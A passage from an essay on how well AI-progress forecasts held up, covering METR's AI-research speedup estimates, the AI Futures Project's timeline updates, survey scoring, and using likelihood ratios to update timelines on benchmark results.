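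The November estimate reversed the worst result of February. METR had judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the total were 1.3, AI alone would account for a factor of only about 1.2. The scenario's grade on its central claim, about AI accelerating AI research, therefore still depends on a speedup that nobody has measured well.

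### Which forecasts get counted

Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI conflicts with several other reviews. The LessWrong user jessicata, who collects public predictions every year, found that most predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the predictions that the Ledger considers the loudest. Five had been settled by August, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true.

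These reviews sample different people. As jessicata points out, people who make loud predictions about next year usually expect something dramatic. Todd relies mostly on panels, where everybody answers the same questions, including people who would never have posted a prediction, so the panels are much better evidence of what informed people expected. The loud predictions are mainly a reason to discount announcements. Todd found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and that things they said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

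Marking forecasts right or wrong at a deadline also loses information. One prediction on jessicata's list gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The prediction failed, but the person who made it was much closer to the truth than the median researcher, who said 2054 and whose forecast nobody could have marked wrong in 2025.

A success rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were. The State of AI Report, which has published predictions annually since 2018, counts 33 of its 69 graded forecasts (48%) as hits, which could be a good or a poor record. On Metaculus, about 30% of yes-or-no questions resolve yes, so a forecaster who always answers no will be right about 70% of the time without providing any useful information.

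Some forecasts can never be scored because the question stops applying. Sage asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and the median respondent gave this a 40% chance. OpenAI then removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the question can no longer be resolved. Faulty questions may also be voided less often than they should be. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), AI agents wrote and resolved 1,499 questions and voided only 0.3% of them. After an expert checked a sample, the researchers estimated that about 4% should have been voided. The other faulty questions were resolved yes or no anyway, so forecasters' scores on them are partly noise.

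### Wrong about the event or wrong about what it means

When AI passes a benchmark years early, transformative AI won't necessarily be early too. A signpost can go wrong because the forecaster misjudged either how likely the event was or how much it would reveal about when transformative AI will arrive.

Suppose the earlier forecaster, who puts 25% on transformative AI by 2040, gave AI a 5% chance in October 2025 of scoring 90% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. She based this on a 10% chance if transformative AI is coming by 2040 and a 3.3% chance if it isn't. Her likelihood ratio is 3, so if AI reaches that score in time, she should raise her probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 50%.

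But she had thought the result was unlikely in both worlds, and it may have been likely in both. If better probabilities would have been 60% and 50%, the ratio is 1.2 and she should move only to 29%. Her FrontierMath forecast was bad in either case. What she should now believe about 2040 depends on which explanation is right, and she can't determine that from the FrontierMath score alone.

Other signposts can help her tell whether the benchmark was easier than it looked. If it was, high scores should come without much improvement in practical work. She could have written in October 2025 that she would use the smaller ratio if FrontierMath passed 90% while the best score on the Remote Labor Index, the test built from freelance projects, stayed below 10%. Anthropic reported 41.3% on that index in November 2026, so she would have had to use the larger ratio.

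Past forecasts give some reason to think that people disagree mainly about what near-term AI progress means for the longer term. Epoch AI found that Sage respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 were slightly more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it by then, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The tournament had a similar result for beliefs about catastrophe, rather than timelines. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, from AI or any other cause.

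These two results are too weak to justify dismissing either side's timelines because of its forecasting record, but they don't show that short-range accuracy is irrelevant. Five benchmarks over one year can't show which of two groups is more accurate when their forecasts were fairly similar, and most of the tournament's resolved questions weren't about AI. The events of 2026 might have distinguished the Sage groups better, since people with short timelines had tended to forecast higher scores on FrontierMath.

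The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and is more closely related to timelines. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts by 3.2 bits, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only about 0.1 bits.

### Whether forecasters moved as they said they would

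Very few people have stated an update rule, seen the result and then published a new forecast. Christiano published a rule but apparently no update, and Cotra published her scores but had no rule. The AI Futures Project has the most complete record.

In its February grading, the AI Futures Project described a forecasting method, which is to write a detailed scenario, wait, measure how fast the world is moving along it, and then make the forecast "correspondingly faster or slower". In *AI 2027*, runaway acceleration in AI research starts at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which gives December 2027. The project then moved the date to mid-2028 because it expected slower growth in computing power and staff.

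In the grading, the authors also listed the measurements they would watch during 2026, including revenue of $55 billion a year for the leading company and an AI that can complete about three weeks of coding work with 80% reliability. Both levels come from the scenario, so readers could tell which results would count as fast. But the authors didn't say how far any of the measurements would move their dates, and they warned that even by the end of the year it would be hard to know whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

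Kokotajlo used the method in August. A pace of 75% implied that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, so in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* he moved his quantitative model's date one month earlier. This was consistent with his rule, but a shift of half a year would have been too, because the rule didn't specify how much weight to give the scenario compared with the model.

The November update was a stricter test. The August model consisted of many simulated futures, each with its own path for how much AI speeds up progress. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. When METR's report suggested that AI had reached that speedup, the team kept only the simulated futures that matched. The median date in those futures was February 2027 for a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that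 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

The August model therefore already contained a conditional forecast, though nobody had worked it out. The team couldn't have tuned it to METR's report, which didn't exist yet. This is about as close as anyone has come to following a rule for updating a timeline.

The February date shouldn't be taken literally, because when something happens that a model considered very unlikely, the few simulated futures that match it may be odd, and often the more likely explanation is that the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for such mistakes without reaching firm conclusions. When the simulations also had to match a smaller speedup of 1.2 in May, they gave later dates. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues all now think the superhuman researcher will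 probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down, whereas in August Kokotajlo gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

That is a very large move to make mainly on one uncertain estimate for one company. But the same team's forecasts had become later during 2025, so the move isn't part of a steady drift toward earlier dates. In the subtitle of its *Q1 2026 timelines update*, the team reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions.

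It would be easy to collect more evidence of this kind. Sage already has its respondents' timelines and their forecasts for 2025, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey, which will be ready to score in January. Asking the people who answered both surveys for their timelines again would show whether those who were most surprised changed their timelines the most. A future survey could also ask respondents at the start how far they would move their timelines if the results came in at twice the expected rate.

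People who grade someone else's forecast can also say in advance what would change their verdicts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also states what evidence would reverse each verdict.
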